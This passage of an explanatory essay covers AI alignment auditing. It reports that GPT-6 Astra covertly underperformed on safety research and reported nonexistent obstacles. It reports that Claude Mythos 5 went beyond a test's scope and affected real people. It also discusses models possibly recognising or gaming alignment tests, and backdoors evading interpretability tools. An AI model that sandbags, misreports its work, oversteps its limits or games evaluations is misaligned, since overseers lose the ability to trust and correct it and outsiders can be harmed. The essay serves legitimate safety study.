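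OpenAI has reported a case of that kind in its GPT-6 Astra model. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, recounts that the model abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. In a set of matched coding tasks, it met about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

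Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, suggests that the model may find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which fits this explanation. If he is right, reading the workspace might show the model's doubts, and suppressing them should narrow the gap. If training has instead produced a habit of working less thoroughly on tasks that resemble forbidden ones, there may be no intention for researchers to find.

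Harmful behaviour can also appear in only some attempts at the same task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had given it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. A model could do this without a hidden goal, by pursuing its assigned task too aggressively, so an audit that looked only for hidden goals might miss the problem.

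### What developers can rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. It judges severe pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about to be "very unlikely". Four considerations support this judgement:

- experience with earlier models
- experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment
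- the particular training that the current models received
- the company's assessment of the models' alignment

Each of these gets a weaker verdict of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the overall judgement depends on how independent they are. For example, if models can recognise tests, that could make both the experience with earlier models and the current assessment misleading. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

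METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

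The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say they didn't change any of their conclusions during the publication process.

Their reasoning offers temporary reassurance about Anthropic's models. As models become more capable, developers will need better evidence of what they aim at, and behavioural tests may not provide it. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests that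 companies report.

### Complete understanding or useful tools?

One response is to seek a complete account of how a model works. Probably the best argument for this is Lucius Bushnaq's point that a description can match a model's usual output while missing most of its circuits. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, draws a broader lesson from GPT-6 Astra. thezvi quotes him as writing that surprises like this are a sign that "you have no idea what's going on in there".

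Supporters of practical tools think partial readings are already useful. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says of older tools such as sparse autoencoders that "they don't speak for themselves", because people still have to interpret their output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their tool as "especially well-suited to auditing workflows", where it can suggest explanations for researchers to check by other methods. For example, the researchers confirmed the explanation for the Russian answers by finding the faulty data, and didn't need to understand the rest of the model to do so.

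The practical approach is better supported as a way of finding problems. Complete accounts of even small language models are still far away. But the argument for completeness is much stronger when a developer wants to conclude that a model has no dangerous aims, because a partial tool can't show what it has missed.

A natural language autoencoder might also be unable to describe some aims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to put its trigger into words even though other methods can detect it in the activations. Their tool also can't show which part of an activation led to a description, or what algorithm the model is running.

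Compute also limits how much the verbaliser can cover. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would produce about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, although long transcripts are common when they audit real agents. Simple probes need little enough compute to run much more widely, but someone has to decide in advance what they should detect.
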